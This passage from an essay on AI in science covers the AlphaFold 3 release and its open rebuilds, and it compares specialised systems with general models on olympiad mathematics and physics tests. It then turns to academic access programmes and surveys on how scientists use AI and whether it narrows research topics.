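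DeepMind soon promised a fuller release within six months. It kept the promise in November 2024, when it published the code for non-commercial use and offered the weights to academics on request. DeepMind decides who gets the weights, and its terms forbid anyone to train a competing structure predictor on the model's output. Academic laboratories waited about six months for the code and weights, and drug companies other than Isomorphic still cannot use them.

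### How quickly others rebuilt it

Several groups went ahead without waiting for the weights. They had the *Nature* paper, which described the method in unusual detail, and the public archive of structures that DeepMind had used.

| System | Builder | First release | Time after the AlphaFold 3 paper | How close it came | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery, a start-up | September 2024 | 4 months | 77% success on a standard test of placing small molecules, against 76% for AlphaFold 3 | Non-commercial at first, later Apache 2.0 |
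| Boltz-1 | Researchers at MIT | November 2024 | 6 months | About level on most tests | MIT, with training code |
| Protenix | ByteDance, the owner of TikTok | Technical report in January 2025 | 8 months | About level on most tests | Apache 2.0, after an earlier non-commercial licence |
| OpenFold3 (preview) | OpenFold, a consortium of academics and companies | October 2025 | 17 months | Level on single RNA molecules, behind on several other tasks | Apache 2.0 |

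The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences allow commercial use, so a drug company can now run a system about as good as AlphaFold 3 on its own computers. Drug companies help fund OpenFold, which the Columbia University biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi co-founded in 2021 to reproduce AlphaFold openly. These companies need a predictor they can adapt and use on secret compounds, but DeepMind's terms don't allow that.

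The letter's signatories were right that many groups would do the same work, but not all of it was wasted. Drug designers need to know both where a molecule binds to a protein and how strongly. AlphaFold 3 predicts only where it binds. Boltz-2, which the Boltz team released in June 2025, predicts both.

### What DeepMind and Isomorphic do now

Isomorphic Labs has kept its later systems private. In February 2026 it announced a "drug design engine" that more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test with unfamiliar combinations of proteins and drug molecules. It published the scores but no code or weights. It also described the method too briefly for anyone to copy, whereas DeepMind had described AlphaFold 3 in enough detail for outsiders to rebuild it in months.

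By the summer of 2026 DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team, though the database and the prediction website are still running. According to 凤凰网科技's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026), a Chinese account of *Financial Times* reporting, Kohli said that DeepMind had for nine years organised each project around one grand scientific challenge, and that this strategy had now changed. The company now concentrates on systems built around Gemini that help scientists and may eventually automate parts of their research. Some of AlphaFold's developers work on these systems, and others have gone to Isomorphic or left the company. John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold 2, went to Anthropic.

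Moult told Randolph that he was not surprised, because DeepMind had solved the problem it set itself. Biologists still have many related problems to solve, such as predicting how a protein changes shape as it works. A company that sets its own goals can leave once it meets them, and scientists who depend on its system then have to hope that someone maintains it. Because AlphaFold has open versions, its users have much less to worry about than customers of a closed service would.

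### What the two releases can settle

AlphaFold 2's success is weak evidence of how often directed programmes succeed, since people study it because it worked. Biologists had also prepared the problem for DeepMind, and the new lines of research came from people like Pauli, who had their own questions.

The effect of openness is hard to isolate from these two releases. Every study of AlphaFold 2 compares proteins or scientists when the predictions were free to all, so none can show how much less biologists would have done with a paid or limited version. AlphaFold 3 is not a clean comparison because it does a different job and was released when biologists already had AlphaFold 2. Academics also had its weights and at least two substitutes within about six months.

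The list of permitted molecules might still allow a proper test of how restricted access affected research. From May to September 2024, researchers could use AlphaFold 3 on the listed compounds but had no comparable substitute for the others. An economist could compare later research on similar compounds on and off the list, much as Williams compared genes that left Celera's control a year apart. The effect of a four-month gap would be hard to detect because biologists take so long to publish, but the ban on commercial use is still in place and provides a longer period to study.

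## Comparative tests: do general models match specialised systems?

DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team and turned to systems built around Gemini, betting that one general model could do much of the work that used to need a separate system for each problem. In contest mathematics, general models had already overtaken DeepMind's specialised systems within a year. The comparison is harder to make for weather, proteins and DNA, because developers in those fields seldom test both kinds of system on the same task. The evidence still favours specialised systems where the answer has to be learned from measurements.

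### Mathematics contests

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives secondary-school students six problems, each worth seven points, in two sessions of four and a half hours each. Contestants have to write full proofs, so guessing the right answer is not enough.

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes two specialised systems that DeepMind tried on the 2024 problems. One of them, AlphaProof, writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A version of Gemini first translated about a million problems from ordinary language into formal language. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove them by searching through possible steps, and learned from each proof that passed the check, so that it could solve harder problems. During the contest it also trained on variations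 of the contest problems until it found full solutions.

AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with an engine that works out the logical consequences of a diagram. On the 2024 geometry problem, it added one point, which created several pairs of similar triangles, and found a proof within 19 seconds.

Together the systems solved four problems and scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved the hardest problem, which only five of the 609 students solved. But people had to translate the problems into formal language first, some of the solutions took up to three days, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

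A year later DeepMind used a general model, Gemini Deep Think. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that it scored 35. It read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit. OpenAI's model also scored 35.

DeepMind had described the trade-off between the two methods in 2024. A computer can check a formal proof, but people have written few of them for a system to learn from. There is far more ordinary mathematical writing, but a model trained on it can invent steps that only look right. By 2025, reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning had made such mistakes rare enough for Deep Think to win gold. Deep Think also explored several solutions in parallel and combined them before it answered. A computer could not check its proofs automatically, so human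 graders had to read them.

DeepMind had adapted Deep Think somewhat for mathematics, giving it extra training on theorem proving, a selected collection of good solutions, and general hints on how to approach IMO problems. The IMO's graders confirmed that the proofs were correct but did not examine how the system had produced them.

In 2026 several AI systems got full marks on the maths Olympiad problems. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports 42 out of 42 for dots-note-3.0, the lightest of three models in a family from the Chinese social media company RedNote. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that Huawei's system, Celia, also got full marks, as did only seven of the 666 students. An American investor, Deedy Das, then gave the problems to systems from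 OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and the mathematics start-up Axiom Math, and all four scored 42.

Das's test was informal. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) used a stricter standard, under which a proof missing one essential step scores zero. Claude Fable 5 still solved all six problems, but GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse when it ran in OpenAI's own coding agent.

| Year | System | Type | Score out of 42 | Graders |
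|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Specialised | 28 | Two mathematicians, under IMO rules |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | General, with extra mathematical training | 35 | IMO |
| 2026 | dots-note-3.0 | Large language model | 42 | IMO |
| 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | General | 42 | Another AI model, with a review by past medallists |

The olympiad can no longer show whether specialised systems are better than general models, because the best of both solve every problem. Companies have since turned to open problems, often using internal models.

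Specialised tools are still useful when mathematicians want a proof that a computer can check. *LEAP* (2026) uses 60 problems at around olympiad level, which Lean experts translated by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model, scored 55.2% on the easier half and 17.6% on the harder half when writing in ordinary language, but it did far worse at writing valid Lean. *LEAP* concludes that the obstacle is coding in Lean rather than mathematical reasoning. That is fair for the easier problems, but the 17.6% score suggests that the model also lacked the mathematical ideas needed for the harder ones.

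A Lean proof can pass every check and still prove the wrong thing. For example, Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and a careless translation of a problem about differences can compile but mean something else. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tests translations from both specialised translators and general models for this kind of error. No program can fully rule it out, because somebody has to compare the formal statement with what the mathematician meant.

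### General models tuned for one subject

Developers can also train a general model further on one subject. This costs much less than building a frontier model, and a university or a small company can do it if the original weights are open.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system of this kind, built on Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open models. It took part officially in the 2026 olympiad and scored 30, one point above the gold cutoff. Its search for proofs used about 1,464 GPU-hours, which would cost around $4,400 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. The tuned system scored higher than AlphaProof had two years earlier on a different set of problems, but 12 points lower than the best general models in 2026. The gap is weak evidence about tuning itself, because nobody has reported how much computing the best general models used on the same problems.

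The system's mistakes are more informative than its score. It received full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. Its built-in checker, a model that judges proofs, had given it about 32 points, which was close to the official total but too high because it gave the two failed proofs too much credit. A second model used as an independent judge made the same mistake. A mathematician working on an open problem would have no official grader to correct such errors.

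OpenAI's life-sciences model applies the same idea to biology, where success is harder to measure. Graders can mark an olympiad proof within a day, but a laboratory may need a year to find out whether a suggested drug target is good. Extra training on biological papers and protocols should help a model plan experiments and interpret results. It is less likely to help with questions the papers do not answer, such as the effect of a mutation nobody has studied, unless the developer also trains the model on DNA data.

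### Weather, proteins, materials and DNA

In *The Scientist and the Simulator*, an essay for AI engineers, Du calls language models "scientists" and specialised models "simulators". Scientists read, reason and propose hypotheses, while simulators learn from data how some part of the world behaves. She argues that reasoning is enough in fields with strong theory, but that other fields need models that learn from data.

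Her examples show that specialised systems are very good at forecasting weather and predicting crystal structures, but they don't show how far behind a chatbot would be, because neither includes a test against a general model. GraphCast, a weather model that DeepMind published in 2023, was more accurate than the leading European physics-based forecast. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip, where the older method took hours on a supercomputer. GNoME, another DeepMind system, proposed 2.2 million new crystal structures, but that figure is only a count of predictions.

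The BioReason test comes closest to a direct comparison. A language model did well with written descriptions of genes but needed the DNA model Evo 2 to interpret their sequences.

Chemistry has a similar split. Alampara and colleagues point out that specialised models have the advantage where a designer can build in a known rule. For example, rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy, and a specialised system with this rule built in doesn't have to learn it.

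General models have no such guarantee. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Yan and colleagues that language models give inconsistent predictions for the same molecule when it is written in different ways. For example, chemists can write ethanol as either CCO or OCC in a common notation, and the predicted boiling point should be the same for both.

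Du's explanation for the difference between fields is mostly right about biology. A physicist can predict how a gas behaves from its temperature and pressure, without following each molecule. Nobody has found a similarly small set of measurements for a cell, which contains billions of protein molecules and at least 130,000 kinds of interaction between them. Which molecules meet can decide whether the cell turns cancerous, so a biologist can't simply average over the interactions.

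Weather doesn't fit her explanation so well. Meteorologists have long known the equations of the atmosphere, yet a learned model still beat the programs that solve them. Materials science also has strong theory, but computers can solve the exact quantum equations for only tens of atoms. Density functional theory, an approximation, extends this to hundreds. GNoME learned from the results of such calculations, and GraphCast from decades of weather records that physics models had helped to fill in. Both systems are useful because they produce answers faster than calculations from theory.

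A better way to divide problems is by whether someone can work out the answer in a reasonable number of steps and check it easily. An olympiad proof meets both conditions. Forecasting tomorrow's rainfall fails the first, even with perfect theory, because the necessary arithmetic can't be done by reasoning in words. Predicting the effect of a new mutation fails both, because the theory is missing and checking the answer requires an experiment.

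Some AI researchers expect general models to overtake specialised systems on more tasks. They cite the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods tend to overtake hand-built ones as computing gets cheaper. What happened to AlphaProof fits this well. IFP replies that specialised models are useful now, and that the datasets needed to build them would improve general models too. The second point is a good reason for governments to pay for data whichever kind of model performs better, since more computing power alone can't make up for measurements no one has taken.

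### A model that predicted orbits without finding gravity

Accurate prediction is not always a sign that a system has found the rule behind the data. Vafa and colleagues tested this with planets, because physicists already know the rule. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton then explained the ellipses with a force that also applies to falling objects and tides:

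$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a transformer like those in chatbots would get from Kepler's description of orbits to Newton's law of gravity by itself.

They simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and turned each into a list of positions at regular intervals. To make the positions look like words in a text, they divided each axis of the map into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that the planet would stay where it was.

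Vafa and colleagues tested whether the transformer had learned Newton's law by training it on new tasks. A physicist who understands gravity needs only a few examples to answer a new question about the same planets, because the answer depends on their masses, positions and velocities. The researchers made 100 small datasets, each with a different quantity calculated from those properties, and trained a separate copy of the transformer on each. A model that used Newton's mechanics would give similar answers for planets in similar states, but the copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

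Vafa and colleagues then trained the model to predict the force itself. For our own solar system they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the model's predictions for the rest were poor. With a larger set of solar systems, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. It found a different law of gravity in each of five samples. One of the formulas was

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

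which leaves out the distance altogether, as did two of the others. A very simple method that knew the planets' true states led the same program to Newton's law all five times, so the data were good enough.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer had learned a collection of shortcuts, each good for one task. They found something similar with the board game Othello, where a model trained on lists of moves had learned only enough about the board to predict the next move. It often got the positions of the pieces wrong, but its errors left the legal next moves unchanged.

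### How far the orbit test applies to today's models

Part of the failure came from the design of the test. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) points out that the bins did not show the transformer which positions were close together. It had to learn, for example, that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, and it never fully learned the layout. Without accurate distances, it could hardly find a law that depends on distance.

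Liu and colleagues gave their own transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added a little random noise during training so that small errors would not build up. It then predicted orbits better than the version that used bins. They looked inside it for quantities from both theories and measured how accurately they could read off each one, with a score of 1 being perfect.

| Past positions the model could see | Newton's force | Shape of the ellipse |
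|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

With a long record of positions, the transformer fitted an ellipse, as Kepler did. With only two, it calculated something very close to the force. Newton's law makes this understandable. If a planet's last two positions are r<sub>t−1</sub> and r<sub>t</sub>, its next one is approximately

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a\,\Delta t^2$$

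where Δt is the time between positions and a is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, so a model with only two positions has to work out the acceleration to do any better.

This answers the claim that transformers cannot represent Newton's mechanics, but it doesn't solve the problem for a scientist looking for an unknown law. Liu and colleagues knew that two positions would be enough because they already knew Newton's law. The ellipse-fitting version also predicted orbits more accurately, so a developer who only wanted good forecasts would have chosen it and never found the force. Vafa and colleagues had also argued that a model can contain a readable quantity without using it on new tasks, and Liu and colleagues did not test for this.

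Both transformers learned one kind of task from one kind of data, and neither was trained on physics texts, so they are more like AlphaFold than ChatGPT. The orbit test is therefore better evidence about specialised systems, and it suggests some caution about them. A model that predicts protein shapes or the weather very well can still fail when conditions change, if it has learned shortcuts that hold only for familiar cases.

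Vafa and colleagues also tested three general models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions along a planet's path, with the true force at ten of them, and asked it to fill in the remaining values. Most of the answers were poor. But they labelled the numbers "outcomes" in the prompt without mentioning force, and they tested only five solar systems. They also asked the models to write out hundreds of numbers as text. A working scientist would have asked for a program that fits a formula, which is a much easier way to find an inverse-square law. All three models are now several generations old, so the result is very little evidence about current agents.

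A chatbot that has read Newton can recite his law, but this doesn't show that it could discover a new one. To test for discovery, researchers would need to use a law absent from the training text, perhaps one invented for a simulated world, and let the model choose its own experiments.

### General agents with specialised tools

Scientists rarely have to choose between general models and specialised systems, and records of how they use AI suggest that the two complement each other. BioReason and the agent that operated the protein-modelling program Rosetta both combined the two.

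Even AlphaProof used Gemini to translate its training problems, a language model to suggest steps, and Lean to check them. General models have since taken over more of the reasoning, but the checker is still separate. *LEAP* proposes to close the gap in formal mathematics with an agent built around a general model, and *Beyond Compilation* tests an agent built on GPT-5.2 that can search for what it needs and try out its translations in Lean.

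The AutoFyn test shows most clearly how much the surrounding software matters. It ran five general models on the same olympiad problems, first in each model's own company's coding agent and then in AutoFyn, a different agent. GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, rose from 20.7 points to 32.0. GPT-5.6 Sol gained only two points, and Claude Fable 5 already had the maximum score. The weaker models still failed on Problem 3 in all eighteen of their runs, with either agent.

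An 11-point gain is larger than the difference between DeepMind's 2024 and 2025 scores, so a university that can't get the newest model can make up some of the difference by building a better agent around an older one, at least on problems whose answers can be checked. Fewer such checks are available in biology, so the agent that named the right cholesterol gene could misread AlphaGenome's scores without the mistake showing in its answer. A specialised tool helps an agent only if the agent uses the tool's output correctly, so tests of these combinations need to grade the steps as well as the result.

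A laboratory that runs the specialised system on its own machines can do some of this checking itself, by repeating a calculation an agent reported and seeing whether the numbers match.

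## Usage records and surveys: what scientists can get and what they do with it

Scientists can combine and check AI models only if they have access to them. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Google announced programmes that give selected academics free use of their leading models, and three developers published studies of what scientists do with AI. The terms of access show who can put questions to the best models. The usage studies, together with analyses of millions of published papers, help to test whether scientists who can ask a model anything study a wide variety of subjects.

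### Who gets free access

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that it would give 100,000 academics free use of its leading models by the end of 2027, starting with 10,000 that summer. *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) sets out the terms. Applicants must prove that they belong to a recognised university or college that awards degrees and does a lot of research. They must also tell OpenAI what they are working on and how they intend to use the models. Each successful applicant in the first group could bring in up to four colleagues from the same institution.

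Within two weeks, OpenAI had received more than 13,000 applications requesting up to 65,000 places. It put later applicants on a waiting list and held a lottery among the eligible ones. If every team had been full size, the 10,000 available places would have been enough for only about 2,000 applications.

In November OpenAI doubled the programme to 200,000 people. OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* describes 50,000 new grants, first come, first served, with applications from 23 November. Each grant covers the recipient and up to two collaborators, so the round could reach 150,000 people. The summer group got GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and higher usage limits, while the new grants are for ChatGPT Plus, which anyone can buy for about $20 a month. The saving is trivial for a laboratory in a rich country, but in a poor country it could determine whether a student uses the model at all.

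Google's offer is a thousandth of that size. Tech.eu's *Google to provide 200 European scientists access to its frontier models* (2026) reports that it includes AlphaFold 3, whose weights academics could already request. Since May 2025, Anthropic's AI for Science programme has given selected researchers free credits to run its models, with an emphasis on biology. Although a chat subscription suits almost anybody, credits are useful mainly to groups that want to run a model over a large dataset or build an agent around it.

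A lottery or a queue has the advantage that nobody has to judge whether the research is worth doing, as panels do when they allot time on the Hubble telescope. A biologist with a half-formed idea has the same chance as one with a polished proposal. A queue is less fair than a lottery, since it favours people who hear about the grants early.

OpenAI wrote in July, "Our strategy is not to decide which scientific problems deserve attention." This fairly describes the programme, but two months earlier the company had itself chosen the Erdős conjecture as a problem for an internal model. Academics in the programme cannot use such models, although some mathematicians have asked for equal access. Some work in biology also needs separate, vetted access.

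The eligibility rule leaves out many scientists at lower-ranked institutions. Scientists at such institutions were among those who gained most when Landsat images became cheaper. Neither an ecologist at a small teaching college nor an independent researcher qualifies for OpenAI's programme. They can still use ChatGPT like any other customer, so the rule mostly costs them money. OpenAI says about 1.3 million people a week already use ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics, more than six times as many as the expanded programme will cover.

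### What the company gets back

OpenAI does not train its models on participants' data by default. It does get their feedback on where the models fail, and it learns from the applications what thousands of research groups are working on. It also uses participants' data in its own research, and its study of how scientists use ChatGPT analysed messages from people in this programme. An automatic classifier sorted the messages, and the research team did not read them, but the promise not to train on data clearly does not rule out analysing it.

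The company may also gain customers. A laboratory that spends a year building its methods around one company's agents will find it hard to switch when the free period ends. Koth makes a broader complaint in *There is a Model for That* (2025), arguing that using corporate AI systems transfers scientific functions to firms whose longevity, openness and goals are uncertain. He thinks science needs AI that is permanently accessible and accountable to the public, but a grant from a company cannot make access permanent.

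None of this makes the programme a bad deal for scientists, but their dependence on it is a reason to keep an alternative. DuPont wanted yearly reports and a share of any revenue from its mice, while OpenAI's July terms require neither.

### Open weights and public computing

The obvious alternative is an open-weight model on a computer that the company doesn't control. In 2022, open models lagged well behind the companies' own. More than 1,000 researchers from over 70 countries built BLOOM, an open language model, and French public research bodies paid for its training. According to Koth, when BLOOM came out in the middle of that year, it matched OpenAI's GPT-3, which was then two years old, on standard tests.

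The lag between open-weight and closed models is now much harder to measure. The system built on Nvidia's open Nemotron models scored lower at the 2026 mathematics olympiad than the best closed models had a year earlier, which would put open-weight models more than a year behind. But a system from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its leading models, got full marks on the same problems in an informal test. Since the olympiad can no longer distinguish between the best systems, it probably makes the strongest open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are on unsolved problems.

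Koth lists several public efforts that could help laboratories that lack the computers to run such models. The UK's AI Research Resource gives academic institutions computing power. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource in the United States also offers prepared datasets and trained models. The Swiss AI Initiative, which began in 2023, brings dozens of institutions together to train their own models. The US Department of Energy has been developing a scientific model called AuroraGPT.

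These efforts probably will not match a frontier developer's spending, but they don't have to. A six-month-old model can summarise a paper about as usefully as the newest one, but the newest may succeed at a hard proof where the older one fails. How much the lag harms science therefore depends on what scientists use the models for.

### What scientists use AI for

*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind, MIT and several other universities, is the broadest study of use so far. It combines 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models and a survey of over 600 scientists. The interactions came from all kinds of users. To find the scientific interactions, the team removed personal chats and schoolwork and kept the occupations in which research is concentrated. Many people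 in those occupations are not scientists, so the team then applied a classifier.

Scientific occupations made up a larger share of Gemini use than of employment. Nearly half of the surveyed scientists used AI every day, and they used specialised models about as often as coding assistants. They used language models for general analysis, code and manuscripts, and specialised models to predict, classify, simulate or generate data within their own field, with little overlap between the two sets of tasks.

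Codreanu and colleagues conclude that general and specialised models are complements, meaning that having one makes the other more valuable. Scientists use the two for different tasks, which fits this conclusion but does not establish it. A laboratory also uses its microscope and its accounting software for different tasks, and neither makes the other more useful. The agents that operate Rosetta or AlphaGenome are better evidence of complementarity, because one model's output feeds the other. A direct test would check whether laboratories that adopt a specialised model then use chatbots more.

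Either way, the pattern weakens the case for developers building only narrow systems, because scientists use general models for jobs that narrow ones can't do.

OpenAI's study covers fewer people in more detail. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics in seven fields. Reading and writing together accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report, puts reading and learning at 28% and writing and communication at 27%.

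Message counts are a poor guide to importance, since a scientist might send thirty messages to tidy up a paragraph and one that changes the direction of her project. Still, the counts suggest that most scientists use the model as an assistant for short jobs. In OpenAI's figures for early summer, work that would take a person four hours or more accounted for only about 7% of requests from the heaviest users in each field, and 3.5% of requests from everyone else. So far, general release has not led thousands of scientists to hand whole projects to the model.

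Anthropic has also published a study, *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which draws on 207,000 research sessions. Its authors include Carolyn Stein, the economist who co-wrote the AlphaFold study with Hill. All three developers sell the product they are studying. *Science at the Frontier* has three authors, who all work for OpenAI in some capacity, though two also hold university posts. Outside researchers have no comparable logs, so they can't repeat the analysis.

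Some of the results are unflattering, which gives some reassurance about bias. 许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, a Chinese account of *Nature*'s report on the OpenAI study, notes that over a quarter of the scientists used AI to evaluate manuscripts, which many journals restrict or forbid. A company that wanted only good publicity might have left that out.

### How much time it saves

Surveyed scientists told Google's team that AI saved them just under seven hours a week, and that they put most of that time back into research. OpenAI asked 251 people in its programme how long their work would take without AI if done to the same quality. On average, they said about 1.9 times as long. The estimate was highest for writing research software, at 2.83 times, and lowest for managing research, at 1.35 times.

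People are bad at judging this sort of thing, and Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, whom 许 quotes, says AI enthusiasts are especially bad at it. Participants in OpenAI's study had applied to use ChatGPT, so they were more enthusiastic than the average academic. Google recruited its respondents through online panels, and Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, warns that these may also over-represent heavy users.

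People who save time with AI spend some of it checking the output. Mihai Codreanu told Hall that 89% of them spend more than a tenth of the time saved on checks, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking is left with five and a quarter. In OpenAI's survey, the most common difficulty was the time needed to check and correct answers, which 45% of respondents named.

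Even an accurate figure for hours saved at a desk would overstate how much sooner a finding arrives. If w<sub>i</sub> is the share of a project that stage i takes without AI, and s<sub>i</sub> is how many times faster AI makes that stage, the whole project speeds up by

$$S = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i / s_i}$$

Take an invented one-year project in experimental biology, and accept the scientists' own estimates for the desk work.

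| Stage | Without AI | Times faster | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3 months | 2.83 | 1.06 months |
| Reading, writing and other desk work | 3 months | 1.9 | 1.58 months |
| Experiments | 6 months | 1 | 6.00 months |
| Whole project | 12 months | 1.39 | 8.64 months |

The project finishes about three months early. Even if the desk work took no time, the project would still need six months, so without faster experiments AI could at most double its speed. Mathematicians don't face this limit, because they can check proofs without a laboratory.

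The Google survey suggests that many scientists are already running into this limit. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Robots may not clear the backlog soon. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories can so far run only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. Work with animals is much harder to automate, and the laboratories can be too expensive for most groups.

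A backlog of hypotheses matters for who should control AI because it means experiments are scarcer than ideas. Wider access to a chatbot then adds to the backlog, and an organisation that can afford to test hypotheses, such as a company with its own robotic laboratory or a public funder, gains influence. However, the survey measured only the share of scientists whose backlog is growing, and a longer list of ideas does no harm if scientists can pick better ones from it.

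Expectations are far higher than the reported savings. Asked to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI, 98% of OpenAI's respondents thought AI would bring it sooner. About half expected it in four to seven years, and 22% in less than three. Mathematicians and statisticians were the most hopeful, with 31% expecting it within three years, compared with 10% of engineers. This difference is consistent with the cost of experiments. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) points out that such a forecast doesn't show whether AI has sped anything up.

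The surveys lack a comparison group. Nobody knows what the same scientists would have done without AI, and those who use it a lot differ from those who don't. OpenAI could fix much of this with data it already has. Its August lottery chose at random among eligible applicants, so the winners and losers should have been alike on average. Comparing what the two groups publish over the next few years would show the effect of free access to a strong model far more reliably than asking scientists to estimate their own productivity. It would understate the effect of AI itself, because the losers could pay for ChatGPT or use a rival, and many will have had a chance to get in through the November round.

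### When scientists ask the model what to study

General release is meant to let scientists choose their own research questions, and it mostly does, though they sometimes leave the choice to the model. According to OpenAI, 68% of the 1,819 scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. Scientists needed only three messages over the study period to be counted. 智东西 breaks down what they asked for.

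| What the scientist asked ChatGPT to do | Share of messages about ideas |
|---|---|
| Improve an idea she already had | 36% |
| Help with a specific question she supplied | 35% |
| Propose what to study | 23% |
| Unclear | 6% |

Liao and colleagues found that scientists often asked the model for proposals while they were still exploring possible directions. Once they reached the stage of choosing a specific research question, they typically supplied their own and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. The model therefore has most influence early on, when a small change of direction can lead to a quite different project.

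In Agrawal, McHale and Oettl's formula, α is productivity in generating questions, and the scientist supplies it. When she asks ChatGPT for a topic, part of α comes from the model, and so depends on how its developer trained it. If thousands of soil chemists ask one model for suggestions, the topics it tends to suggest could affect the direction of the field, even if OpenAI has no view on which problems in soil chemistry deserve attention.

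Commenting on the study, research integrity consultant Elisabeth Bik said she fears that scientists who get their ideas from AI will crowd into the same popular topics, 许 reports. Chris Liao himself calls the effect on ideas an important open question, since the study did not follow any suggestion through to a published paper.

One randomised experiment, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), followed ideas through to results. It recruited 43 expert researchers and randomly assigned each an idea written by either another expert or a language model. Reviewers scored the ideas before and after the researchers carried them out. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more on every measure, including novelty and effectiveness, and the human ideas ended up ahead on many measures. Random assignment makes this better evidence about cause than any of the surveys, but the experiment was small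 and used models that are now old. A current model might do much better.

The quality of individual ideas is also separate from their variety. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, points out that a thousand proposals can each look new compared with the literature and still all be variations on a few templates. A scientist who asks for one good idea can't notice this, because somebody would have to look at everyone's ideas together to see it.

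### Whether topics are becoming narrower

The best-known attempt to do that for published science is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* later accepted. It examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. A language model classified the papers by title and abstract, identifying 310,957 that used AI, and its labels agreed well with those of human experts.

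Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and led their first project 1.37 years earlier. Ambitious and well-funded scientists were probably quicker to adopt AI, so the tools don't account for all of the difference. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared people with similar early careers, but they accept that they can't fully establish the cause.

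To measure variety, they used a second model to turn each paper into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then took 1,000 AI papers at random from one field, found their average position **c**, and measured how far away the most distant paper was:

$$KE = \max_{i} \lVert \mathbf{p}_i - \mathbf{c} \rVert$$

They repeated this 1,000 times, did the same for papers without AI, and compared the medians. The AI papers covered 4.63% less ground. The gap appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of the 200-plus sub-fields.

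Hao and colleagues also found that engagement was 22% lower around AI papers, meaning that later papers that built on the same AI paper cited one another less often. Ten papers that cite the same original form 45 pairs, and in each pair the newer paper could cite the older. If nine pairs include such a citation, engagement is 20%, and a 22% reduction would leave about seven. Hao and colleagues describe the result as "lonely crowds", in which scientists work on the same popular topic without reading each other's work and sometimes repeat it. This may be a more serious finding than the loss of 5% of the ground, because Polanyi's helpers could speed each other up only by watching what the others were doing.

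The method does not fully support the headline claim that AI adoption has shrunk the range of topics scientists study. AI papers made up 0.75% of the total and covered less ground than an equal number of other papers, but the remaining 99.25% could have covered the same topics as before. AI papers also share a vocabulary, so a language model will rate two abstracts that both mention neural networks as somewhat similar even if one is about earthquakes and the other about magma. Papers that rely on electron microscopes might look narrow for the same reason.

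Most of the study's data come from before chatbots, when the common methods were specialised models that someone had to train on a dataset. The availability of data best explained where AI papers clustered. Specialised models depend more on plentiful data than general models do, so the use of general models may spread more evenly. Hao and colleagues report, as a preliminary result, that papers since 2023 look consistent with the earlier pattern.

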